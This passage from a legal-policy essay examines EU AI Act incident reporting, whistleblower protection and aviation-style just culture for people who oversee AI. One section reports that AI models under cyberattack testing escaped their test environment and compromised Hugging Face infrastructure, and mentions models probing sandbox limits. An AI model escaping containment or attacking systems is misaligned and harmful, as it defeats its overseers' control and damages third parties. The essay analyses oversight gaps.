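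Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The ambulance service and the provider therefore have a good reason to want to hear from the dispatcher, but the threat of a fine doesn't give the dispatcher any reason to trust them.

### The provider investigates its own product

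After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of such alterations.

This last rule could help the dispatcher. If the provider had to keep the version that produced the wrong ranking, an investigator could check what was on the dispatcher's screen and whether the system made the same mistake with similar calls. The same logs would show how quickly the dispatcher accepted the ranking.

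But the provider has an interest in the result, because it may have to repair or withdraw its product if it finds a defect. A finding that the dispatcher should have noticed the problem would cost it much less. Article 73 doesn't give the dispatcher a right to be heard in the investigation or to see the findings. It also doesn't stop the ambulance service from giving the provider the dispatcher's own account of the mistake.

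### When the report takes another route

Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights where other EU laws already require similar reports, as they do for medical devices that use AI and for some other high-risk systems. If a radiologist's AI system misses a tumour and the patient is harmed, the case therefore normally falls under the medical-device rules.

Those rules are better for the radiologist in one respect. As the Commission notes in its draft, EU medical-device law counts a "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident. If a confusing screen led the radiologist to misread the AI's result, the manufacturer can't treat the mistake as a purely human failing.

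Article 73 doesn't apply to AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have separate legislation. An air traffic controller who oversees AI may be better protected than the dispatcher, because Regulation 376/2014 still protects people who report aviation events. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery either. The Commission must write machinery requirements that reflect the article by August 2028, but the European Union did not ask it to add protection for the people who operate the machines.

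Some reports will go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 75(1a), a provider reports there if its high-risk system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, or belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure. The deadlines are the same, and the AI Office passes the information on to the provider's national authority.

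Suppose an AI company screens job applicants with a system it built on its own model. The system rejects women much more often than equally qualified men, and a recruiter approves its rankings for months. If the AI Office inspects the company, officials may ask staff for explanations and record their answers. Under Article 75a(8), the information they collect may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which should make it harder to use the recruiter's answers in an unrelated case.

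This limit is much weaker than aviation's. It allows information to be used to enforce the Act, so the AI Office can use the recruiter's answers to fine the company. The company is also entitled to negotiated access to the AI Office's file. It can't see confidential information, but the Act has no specific rule against disclosing what an employee told the inspectors. The limit also covers only what the AI Office collects under Article 75a, not the company's incident report, which arrives under Article 75.

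### What applies now

The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept the Act's general start date:

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| **Article 73**, the provider's report to the authority | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
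| **Article 26(5)**, the deployer's report to the provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| **High-risk systems for public authorities** that were on the market before those dates | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Read by itself, the first row means providers have had to report serious incidents since August. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed Section 1. A provider could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so there is nothing to report.

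Article 111(2) supports the provider's argument, because it exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Every system now in use falls into this group. It would be odd for the Act to require incident reports about these systems today and then exempt them in December 2027.

The stronger argument therefore seems to be that Article 73 has no practical effect yet, though this isn't certain. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date, but it predates the amendment. The legislators' explanation of the new dates mentions only Sections 1 to 3. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a view on what the delay means for Article 73. A cautious provider would probably report a death anyway.

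Either way, Article 26(5) does not yet oblige the ambulance service to tell the provider anything. The AI Act's reporting chain may take even longer to start working in the caseworker's benefits office, possibly until August 2030 if the office's system was on the market before December 2027 and its design stays the same.

### Whose error caused the harm?

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and collected comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so its position on human error may still change.

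The draft defines indirect harm broadly. In one example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The AI still counts as an indirect cause despite the doctor's involvement, because the harm would not have happened without the AI's mistake. On this reasoning, the death after the wrong ranking is a serious incident even though the dispatcher accepted the ranking.

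The next paragraph of the draft, however, excludes incidents due to "the wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The Commission doesn't explain which errors are unexpected, and the provider decides first. If the provider calls the dispatcher's mistake unexpected, it can conclude that it has nothing to report. It then avoids the authority's attention by treating the death as the dispatcher's fault, which makes the dispatcher a moral crumple zone.

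The provider should lose this argument in most cases. Legislators warn about automation bias in the Act, and an error common enough to need that warning can hardly be unexpected. The exclusion makes more sense when someone used the call-ranking system for a purpose its provider had ruled out and could not have foreseen.

But the provider may never have to make the argument in public. If it decides not to report the death, the authority might not hear about it unless the ambulance service reports it, as Article 26(5) will require. The service may also prefer to blame the dispatcher, because otherwise the explanation could be that the service gave dispatchers too little time or training.

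### Near misses fall outside

Article 3(49) covers only events that lead to harm. If the dispatcher had noticed the chest pain and sent an ambulance in time, the AI would have made the same mistake, but Article 73 wouldn't require anyone to report it. The Commission confirms in its draft that the Act doesn't require anyone to report mere "incidents". The draft doesn't discuss near misses, although it cites the OECD, which uses the term "AI hazard" for events that could cause harm.

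Other EU laws define reportable incidents more broadly, sometimes requiring reports before any harm occurs. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires essential services to report incidents that have caused severe disruption or are "capable of causing" it. A separate directive on critical services also covers potential disruption.

A near miss may still trigger duties under another part of Article 26(5), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. One caught error would rarely be reason enough, but twenty wrong rankings of heart-attack calls in a week probably would be.

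This rule is stricter than learning requires. An ambulance service that reports the danger has to switch the system off, so its managers may prefer not to conclude that the system is dangerous. Their decision would be easier if they could also send the authority a report with no automatic consequences.

The benefits office caseworker who caught the misread back payment in file 20418 prevented any harm, so the catch is not reportable under the Act. Even the 70 wrong approvals might not be, because the Commission would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it significantly interfered with them on a large scale. If a family lost its home and a parent became seriously ill as a result, that could count as serious harm to health, but by then the office would have missed the chance to prevent it.

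### Compared with aviation

Regulation 376/2014 also requires organisations to send reports to an authority, but it starts with the individual:

| | Article 73 of the AI Act | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A high-risk system contributes to one of the listed harms | An event may represent a significant risk to aviation safety |
| **Near misses** | No duty to report them and no separate channel for them | Covered, with a voluntary channel for other events and hazards |
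| **Who must report** | The provider, after hearing from the deployer or learning of the harm itself | Pilots, controllers and other individuals, then their organisations |
| **Recipient** | A market surveillance authority or the AI Office, both of which can penalise companies | Usually independent handlers at the employer, then the national authority or EU agency |
| **Permitted use** | Includes enforcement, subject to general confidentiality rules | Aviation safety only, not blame or liability |
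| **Protection of individuals** | None in Article 73 | Limits on state proceedings and on penalties from employers, except for serious misconduct |
| **Independent investigation** | Not required; the provider must investigate, and the authorities may | A separate safety body investigates accidents and serious incidents under another regulation |

Under Article 73, the dispatcher can't earn protection by filing a report, as a pilot can, because a company writes the report for an enforcement authority. The dispatcher is only mentioned in it.

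The two laws also have different aims. The Commission lists early warning among the purposes of Article 73, along with "clear accountability for providers, and to a certain extent as well users". Accountability is a reasonable aim for a law about commercial products, but it makes the article a poor way to collect candid accounts of human error, because everyone who contributes to a report knows that an authority may use it to decide whom to penalise.

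The general confidentiality rules in Article 78 don't solve this. They require authorities to protect interests such as trade secrets and the conduct of inspections, but the list doesn't mention the employee whose mistake set off the report.

### The Hugging Face incident

A separate reporting rule, Article 55(1)(c), already applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. These companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Commitment 9 of the code sets deadlines for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model.

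In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, including one it had not released, were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

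OpenAI also told the AI Office, so the reporting route worked in the most basic sense. The Commission then used its new enforcement powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

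The information still came slowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The regulator was apparently still trying to establish the number of incidents four months after the attack.

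Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. Unreleased models are difficult because the Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market, and a company could test a model internally for months before releasing it there.

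The incident shows how little this reporting route covers the people who oversee AI. Someone at OpenAI had to set up the test, decide how closely to watch it and respond when it went wrong. If an engineer had noticed the models probing the edge of the test environment a week earlier, they could have provided the most useful warning. Article 55 would not have required OpenAI to report that near miss, or to treat the engineer fairly if they admitted dismissing an earlier alert. None of the Commission's questions that Uuk lists was about how the companies treat staff who report mistakes.

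When the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models, it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That reassures companies, but an engineer might want the same assurance from their manager.

The code comes closer to just culture in Measure 8.3, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines with the rest of Commitment 8. Companies that follow the code must promote a "healthy risk culture", which could reasonably include fair treatment after honest errors. But the code is for developers of the most powerful models, so it doesn't protect a dispatcher or a caseworker whose employer only uses one.

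### Would aviation's rules fit?

The Commission could make the simplest improvement without new legislation, by stating in its final guidance that accepting a plausible wrong output is an expected error and that providers must therefore report the resulting harm. It could also borrow from medical-device law the idea that a mistake caused by a badly designed screen is partly a fault in the product. An employer could still discipline the dispatcher, but the provider would no longer gain anything by blaming them.

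Near misses are harder to include, because a duty to report every error from a faulty update could overwhelm the authorities. The Commission defended its narrow reading of fundamental-rights breaches as a way to avoid reports that authorities don't need to act on. Some European aviation authorities still struggle to analyse the reports they receive, despite having far more experience.

A voluntary channel would avoid much of this problem, especially if deployers reported each fault only once, to a shared body that can't penalise anyone. The market surveillance authority would then hear about faults that looked dangerous without having to read every caught error.

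The most controversial change would be to stop authorities from using reports to assign blame. An aviation authority loses fairly little by giving up this use, since it also licenses pilots, inspects airlines and can get recorded flight data. Authorities that enforce the AI Act are new and know much less about what happens inside companies. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several organisations and researchers complained that the most demanding duties for powerful models depend on what providers declare about themselves. If a provider's report could never count against it, a company that had known about a dangerous defect for months could report it just before an inspection and escape a penalty.

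This is a strong objection to protecting companies but a much weaker one to protecting the dispatcher. The EU could let authorities use a report against the provider or the ambulance service while barring everyone from using it to punish an individual for an honest error. The dispatcher still wouldn't be fully protected, because a service that had just paid a large fine might look for other reasons to get rid of them. But this would be better than the current rules, which don't try to separate the two uses.

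*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, describes similar conflicts between the goals of some proposed reporting systems. Finding companies that broke the law requires names and evidence that can be used in proceedings, but people need to speak freely if a system is meant to find out why they miss errors. One report can't easily serve both purposes, which is why aviation keeps its safety investigations separate from decisions about fault.

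AI could also have separate safety investigators, at least for deaths. They would need access to the provider's model and the deployer's records, and they could interview the dispatcher without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment. Examining every wrong benefits decision would be impractical, just as aviation investigators don't examine every misheard clearance.

Adding employee protection to the AI Act also faces a legal obstacle. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for the internal market but excludes provisions "relating to the rights and interests of employed persons". Regulation 376/2014 rests instead on the treaty's transport rules. The obstacle may not be decisive, since the EU's whistleblower directive protects employees and rests partly on Article 114, but that directive also relies on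 several other articles.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets national governments keep or introduce laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. A country could therefore forbid deployers from penalising overseers for honest errors they report, and could do so before the EU's reporting duties take effect.

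## Does whistleblower law protect an overseer who reports an error?

Whistleblower law does little for an overseer who reports their own honest mistake, because it protects people who report that somebody has broken the law. Just culture covers the reporting of errors, often the reporter's own. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can help an overseer who reports that an employer gives reviewers too little time or has concealed an incident, but for now the protection often depends on national law or on duties that have yet to take effect.

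### What counts as a breach

The EU's main whistleblowing law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), is meant to improve the enforcement of EU law. Article 5 therefore defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful under one of the EU laws the Directive covers, or that defeats the purpose of one. These laws include those on product safety, transport safety and data protection.

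Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The European Union did not change this article when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it postponed many of the duties whose breach an overseer might want to report.

People can report reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are "very likely to occur", as well as attempts to conceal them. Article 6 requires only that they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope. Under the preamble, people who report inaccurate information by "honest mistake" keep their protection. An honest mistake here means being wrong about what somebody did, such as reporting a legal system as illegal, rather than approving a bad recommendation and then admitting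 it.

The Directive protects employees, civil servants, contractors, trainees and former workers, so almost any overseer could qualify. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of their connection with the person who reports.

### Where an overseer can report

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. Public bodies must have one too, although member states may exempt small ones, such as towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. The employer must acknowledge the report within seven days, choose an impartial person or department to follow up, and give feedback within another three months.

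The overseer can also go straight to a national authority, which has similar deadlines but may take six months to give feedback in justified cases. Going public is riskier because the Directive protects people who do so only in certain situations, for example if the authority failed to take appropriate action in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

Article 6 ties protection to these channels, so a caseworker who tells an error-reporting team about an impossible quota may have trouble relying on the Directive if the team isn't part of the office's official whistleblowing channel. The office could designate the team as that channel, but then the same people would receive both admissions of honest errors and accusations of lawbreaking.

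### Retaliation and the burden of proof

Article 19 bans every form of retaliation, including threats. Its examples include dismissal and subtler measures, such as a poor appraisal, a transfer of duties, withheld training or a psychiatric referral.

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof. Suppose an engineer reports that her AI company hid a serious incident from the AI Office, and two months later she gets a poor appraisal. In court, she only has to show that she made the report and suffered a detriment. The court must presume retaliation unless the company proves that the appraisal had "duly justified grounds". If she wins, national law must give her full compensation. Regulation 376/2014 doesn't give pilots a similar presumption, so in this respect whistleblower law is stronger than aviation's version of just culture.

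The engineer's immunity has limits, however. She isn't liable for disclosing confidential information if she reasonably believed it necessary to reveal the breach, or for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. Article 21(4) leaves other liability to ordinary law, so if she had dismissed an alert shortly before the incident, the company could still discipline her for that.

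The outcome is less clear if the company knows about the dismissed alert only because she mentioned it in her report. She could argue that the report prompted the discipline, which would make it retaliation. The preamble supports her, because under it the employer should have to show that its action was "not linked in any way to the reporting". The company could reply that dismissing an alert is a justified ground for discipline, whoever revealed it. The company probably has the better argument, since the articles are binding and the preamble only helps to interpret them, but a national court might disagree. In aviation, the rule against prejudice based on a report protects someone in this position who made an honest error.

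### Four overseers

Whether the Directive protects an overseer depends heavily on what they report:

| What the overseer reports | Protection in December 2026 | Once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Their own missed error** | Usually none, though data protection law may help | Usually still none, because the mistake itself doesn't breach the AI Act |
| **A near miss with no breach** | None, unless a breach is very likely to follow | The same, but a fault in the system is more likely to involve a breach |
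| **Reviewers lack time or authority** | Uncertain | Likely |
| **Someone concealed an incident** | Yes in some sectors, uncertain in others | Likely, if the Act required someone to report the incident |

The first overseer is the caseworker who approved a misread back payment. That mistake doesn't infringe the AI Act. The decision may break national benefits law, but the Directive doesn't normally cover breaches of that law.

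The caseworker might have a better chance of protection if they report a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Directive does cover. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the office has recorded the wrong income for a family. A caseworker who reported this as a suspected breach could qualify for protection for making the report, but the office could still discipline them for approving the file.

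The burden of proof might still help the reporter. If several caseworkers had approved 70 files with the same error and the office disciplined only the one who spoke up, the office would struggle to explain why. But if it disciplined all of them, the reporter would be no better off than the others.

The second overseer catches the misread payslip before approving the file. Nobody has broken the law, so there is usually no breach to report. The Directive would apply if the same fault was very likely to cause unlawful decisions elsewhere, and could apply if the caseworker reasonably but wrongly believed the fault was illegal. A colleague who knew the fault was legal would have no such protection for an equally useful report.

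This gap matters more when the reporter had approved the file and a colleague stopped it just in time than when the reporter caught the error. Employers have little reason to punish someone for catching an error.

### Reporting that human review doesn't work

The third overseer reports that caseworkers have 42 seconds for a check that takes three minutes, or that managers won't let them reject a recommendation. This report fits whistleblower law much better, because the employer is at fault. Article 26(2) will require deployers to give overseers the necessary authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, but a deployer would struggle to argue that overseers have enough support if nobody could complete the check in the time allowed.

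However, Article 26(2) won't apply to benefits systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a caseworker could try to report a breach as very likely to occur once it does. That might work a few weeks before the start date, but the argument is much weaker a year ahead, when the office still has time to change the quota.

Until then, the caseworker would need to find another breach:

- **Data protection.** Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If caseworkers approve everything because they have no time to read it, the human review may exist only on paper.
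- **AI literacy.** An office that had done nothing to support its staff's AI literacy would probably be in breach of Article 4 of the AI Act, but one that offered a short course might not be, however unrealistic its quota.
- **Workplace safety.** A separate EU directive protects workers who ask their employer to deal with hazards to workers. This could help if the workload was making caseworkers ill, but the main danger here is to the families who depend on benefits.

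A caseworker shouldn't need to know all this before reporting an impossible workload. Article 20 of the Directive gives people who report access to free, independent advice, which could help, but someone who has to consult an adviser first may decide not to report.

### Reporting a concealed incident

The fourth overseer is the dispatcher who accepted an AI system's ranking of a man with chest pain as non-urgent. After the man dies, a manager tells the dispatcher to leave the AI out of the incident record. Once Article 26(5) applies, hiding such a death from the system's provider will be a breach, and the Directive will protect the dispatcher for reporting the breach.

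The dispatcher's position is currently uncertain. The Directive covers attempts to conceal a breach, but an incident isn't necessarily a breach, and the AI Act doesn't yet require the service to report this one. Falsifying the record may well break national law, but that would help the dispatcher only if national whistleblower law covers such falsification.

Other overseers already have better protection. The engineer whose company hid an incident can rely on Article 55, which already applies. A radiologist could report that the manufacturer of an AI medical device had hidden an incident, because the Directive covers product safety law. The radiologist doesn't have to work for the manufacturer, since people can also report breaches at organisations they deal with through their work.

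The service couldn't punish the dispatcher for reporting the cover-up, but it could still try to discipline them for accepting the wrong ranking. A dispatcher who expected this might decide it was safer to go along with the manager.

### Why national law matters

A directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, so an overseer usually relies on national law in court. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide for potential AI whistleblowers, found that every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025. But they noted that in 2024 the Commission had found shortcomings in several of these laws, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. They also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws.

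If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and leaves out the AI Act, someone who works for a private company may find it hard to rely on Article 87. A public employee might have a better chance, because people can sometimes invoke a directive directly against the state. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet chosen a regulator to receive whistleblowers' reports about AI.

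Member states can also offer more protection than the Directive requires. Article 2(2) lets them extend protection to other areas of law, and Article 25 lets them give reporters stronger rights. The benefits caseworker might therefore have protection in one country but not in another for the same report about the same software.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office opened its own channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language and use a secure inbox to answer questions. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives the response times:

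| The AI Office's response | Deadline |
|---|---|
| **Confirm that it received the report** | 7 working days |
| **Say whether it has the power to handle the case** | 14 working days |
| **Give feedback on what it has done** | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with third parties. The initiative, which supports people who want to report problems at AI companies, had advised the AI Office on the channel's policies. It thought the safeguards were promising but said it couldn't verify them in practice.

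When the tool opened, its main protection was confidentiality, because Article 87 didn't yet apply. Someone who reports through it today can also invoke the Directive, which treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but they don't get the EU's protection against retaliation.

The tool is only for people with a professional connection to certain companies. These companies include providers of general-purpose models. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that they also include providers and deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A recruiter whose company screens applicants with a system built on the company's own model could therefore use the tool.

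The benefits caseworker could normally use the AI Office's reporting channel too if the software's supplier also made the underlying model. Otherwise, the caseworker should go to a national authority. Few caseworkers will know who made the model, but the AI Office can refer reports it receives by mistake to national channels.

Anyone, even without a professional connection, can also use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises. But the tool requires users to give their name, so it is a poor choice for an overseer who fears their employer.

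Engineers who test unreleased models face a further uncertainty. Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether the Directive protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of its AI. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included an unreleased one, so this uncertainty could affect the kind of case in which a regulator most needs an insider to report.

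### Protection at AI companies

Developers of the most powerful models can also promise protection voluntarily, under Measure 8.3 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against workers who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Other examples are telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year (the non-profit Future of Life Institute, 2025), letting staff challenge decisions (Georgetown University's research centre CSET), and having internal reporting channels that staff use and the company responds to (the security professionals' association ASIS International).

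These examples are usefully broader than the Directive because a risk or a questionable decision doesn't have to involve a breach. An engineer who noticed a model probing the limits of its test environment could raise the problem without first deciding whether it was illegal. But the examples don't include a guarantee of fair treatment for an engineer who admits having missed the warning signs.

The code also preserves all obligations under the Directive, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a statement published with the code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting called whistleblower protection a remaining gap and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office. That channel opened four months later.

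California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, it protects people who report violations of its requirements or disclose "specific, substantial dangers" to the public. The second protection could cover a serious danger even if the company had broken no rule. The law would be unlikely to help someone who reports an ordinary near miss, and it offers no general amnesty for the reporter's own mistakes. A US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a proposal when the AI Whistleblower Initiative wrote about the EU tool in 2025.

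### Aviation has separate rules

In the Directive's preamble, the EU legislators described how existing EU aviation and maritime rules protect workers from retaliation when they report "their own honest mistakes", and called this "just culture". They did not extend that protection to every other sector.

The Directive keeps aviation's reporting rules in place. Part II of its annex lists Regulation 376/2014 among the laws with their own reporting rules, which continue to apply under Article 3. The Directive covers whatever those rules don't regulate.

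Both laws can therefore protect an air traffic controller. If the controller reports having misheard a pilot, Regulation 376/2014 protects them, provided the mistake was honest. If they report that their employer falsified training records, they can also rely on the Directive, including its reversed burden of proof. The benefits caseworker can rely only on the Directive.

### Could whistleblower law do the work of just culture?

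Member states have good practical reasons to build on the Directive. Employers, authorities and courts already have channels, deadlines and remedies for whistleblowers, which a state could extend to overseers. Many useful reports are also about the employer, not the reporter. Letting caseworkers safely report an impossible quota, for example, may prevent far more errors than letting them safely admit to a single wrong approval.

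Whistleblower law also helps by reversing the burden of proof. A manager who wants to punish someone for an honest error can usually find another reason, such as slow work or a poor attitude, but the law at least requires the manager to prove that reason.

But whistleblower law exists to help authorities enforce rules. According to the preamble, authorities should keep reports retrievable so they can use them as evidence in enforcement. An overseer who wants to explain how they missed an error would therefore have good reason to prefer aviation's ban on using reports to assign blame.

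If the caseworker reports that a colleague approved ten wrong files, the colleague is a "person concerned" under the Directive, with the right to be heard and the presumption of innocence. These rights ensure a fair process, but they don't prevent punishment for an honest error. Regulation 376/2014 protects the people mentioned in a report as well as the person who makes it. Without that protection, caseworkers might keep quiet about each other's mistakes out of loyalty.

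Removing the requirement for a breach would protect overseers who report near misses, but Article 21(4) would still leave them liable for their own errors. Removing that limit as well would go too far, because a manager who had ordered staff to falsify reviews could escape discipline by reporting it first. Legislators would need to separate honest errors from recklessness, which is the hardest part of just culture and something whistleblower law has never had to do.

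A member state could combine the two approaches. It could protect reports of honest errors, but not of reckless or deliberate conduct, and use the Directive's burden of proof. An employer who disciplined a caseworker after such a report would have to prove that the caseworker had been reckless or that the discipline was for something else. The caseworker could report a misread payslip without having to work out whether anyone had broken EU law.

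## Can courts and injured people still get at a protected report?

Courts and injured people can often get at a protected report. An employer's promise not to punish an honest error doesn't bind a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer. Even European aviation law leaves criminal trials and civil claims largely to each country. Prosecutors may not need the report, because they can question the people involved and collect other records. Injured people also have good reasons to want the facts, and confidentiality that protects a worker can also protect a negligent organisation.

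### Where aviation's protection ends

Suppose a passenger breaks an arm because an airline captain misheard a clearance, and the captain reports the mistake. Article 16(7) of Regulation 376/2014 keeps the report out of disciplinary and administrative proceedings against the captain. That protection does not cover criminal or civil proceedings, although member states may extend it to both. The regulation's preamble leaves the passenger's right to sue entirely to national law. The airline could point to Article 15, which bars it from sharing reports to attribute blame, but the regulation doesn't expressly cover court orders to hand over a report.

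Roderick van Dam, a former head of the legal service at EUROCONTROL, explained in *Open reporting in civil aviation* that states have kept criminal justice almost entirely for themselves. He argued that only a prosecutor and ultimately a court, not a chief pilot or control room supervisor, can decide whether a mistake was honest or criminal. A prosecutor could therefore charge someone even after an employer's panel had cleared them under every question in Reason's decision tree.

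### The nurse and the medicine cabinet

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain injury at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She needed a scan and was prescribed the sedative Versed for it. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to fetch the drug from a computerised medicine cabinet.

KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* describes what happened next. Vaught typed "VE" for Versed, not realising that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam. When Versed didn't appear, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Vaught overlooked several warning signs, including that vecuronium is a powder and Versed a liquid. She injected Murphey and left her to be scanned. By the time anyone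 discovered the mistake, Murphey was brain-dead.

Vaught reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her. In 2018 an anonymous tip alerted regulators to the error. The state health department told state investigators, who opened a criminal case. The department closed its own case against Vaught without action, but it reversed that decision after police arrested her in 2019, and the nursing board revoked her licence.

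At the trial in March 2022, prosecutors presented the override as reckless. Vaught had told the nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, and that the hospital had instructed them to do so because of delays at the cabinets. A former colleague testified that all the hospital's nurses had faced such delays. According to Michigan Public's *Former nurse found guilty in accidental injection death of 75-year-old patient* (2022), the hospital's medication safety officer replied that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before the error. Vaught's lawyer argued that she could not have recklessly ignored a danger if she believed she had the right drug.

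The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence, and of gross neglect. She faced up to eight years in prison, but KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the judge gave her three years' probation and said the conviction would be expunged if she completed it.

The jury apparently wasn't convinced that Vaught had knowingly taken the risk. If she hadn't, Marx would probably call the mix-up human error and the skipped checks at-risk behaviour, and recommend coaching. But in Tennessee, serious negligence can be a crime even without recklessness, so the court applied a lower threshold for punishment than just culture does.

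Better protection for Vaught's report would probably not have prevented her conviction. The criminal investigation followed the tip, and the jury heard a recorded interview in which she admitted the error to law enforcement officials. Legal privilege, such as that under the American Patient Safety Act, can keep a document out of court, but it doesn't stop an investigator from asking its author about the same events.

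### Three controllers at Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 began its take-off run at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. Visibility was poor, but the pilots saw the 747 and stopped in time.

The article *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes how this happened. After unclear radio messages from the truck, an assistant controller, who had no ground radar screen, told a trainee controller where she thought the tow was. He saw the tow at the edge of the runway on his own screen, concluded that it had finished crossing, and cleared the 767 for take-off. His coach was also working as the tower's supervisor, and a new panel for the runway's stop lights had ambiguous buttons. The Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all on matters such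 as design, staffing and coaching.

Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged all three controllers with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In August 2001 a court acquitted the assistant and fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each. Those two appealed, and the prosecutor appealed the acquittal. In September 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. It treated the case as an infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame, and the controllers could not appeal again. The judges acknowledged that the tower's equipment had been "less than optimal" and that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives.

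Prosecutors can also use a safety investigation to bring charges. In March 2011, two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways at Zurich. A Swiss prosecutor used the public investigation report to charge the controller, Fabian Hummel, who describes the case in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023). Hummel was afraid of every official-looking letter, and Switzerland's highest court did not clear him until October 2019. Another Swiss controller lost a final appeal over a 2013 incident and had to pay a fine.

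### Do prosecutions stop people reporting?

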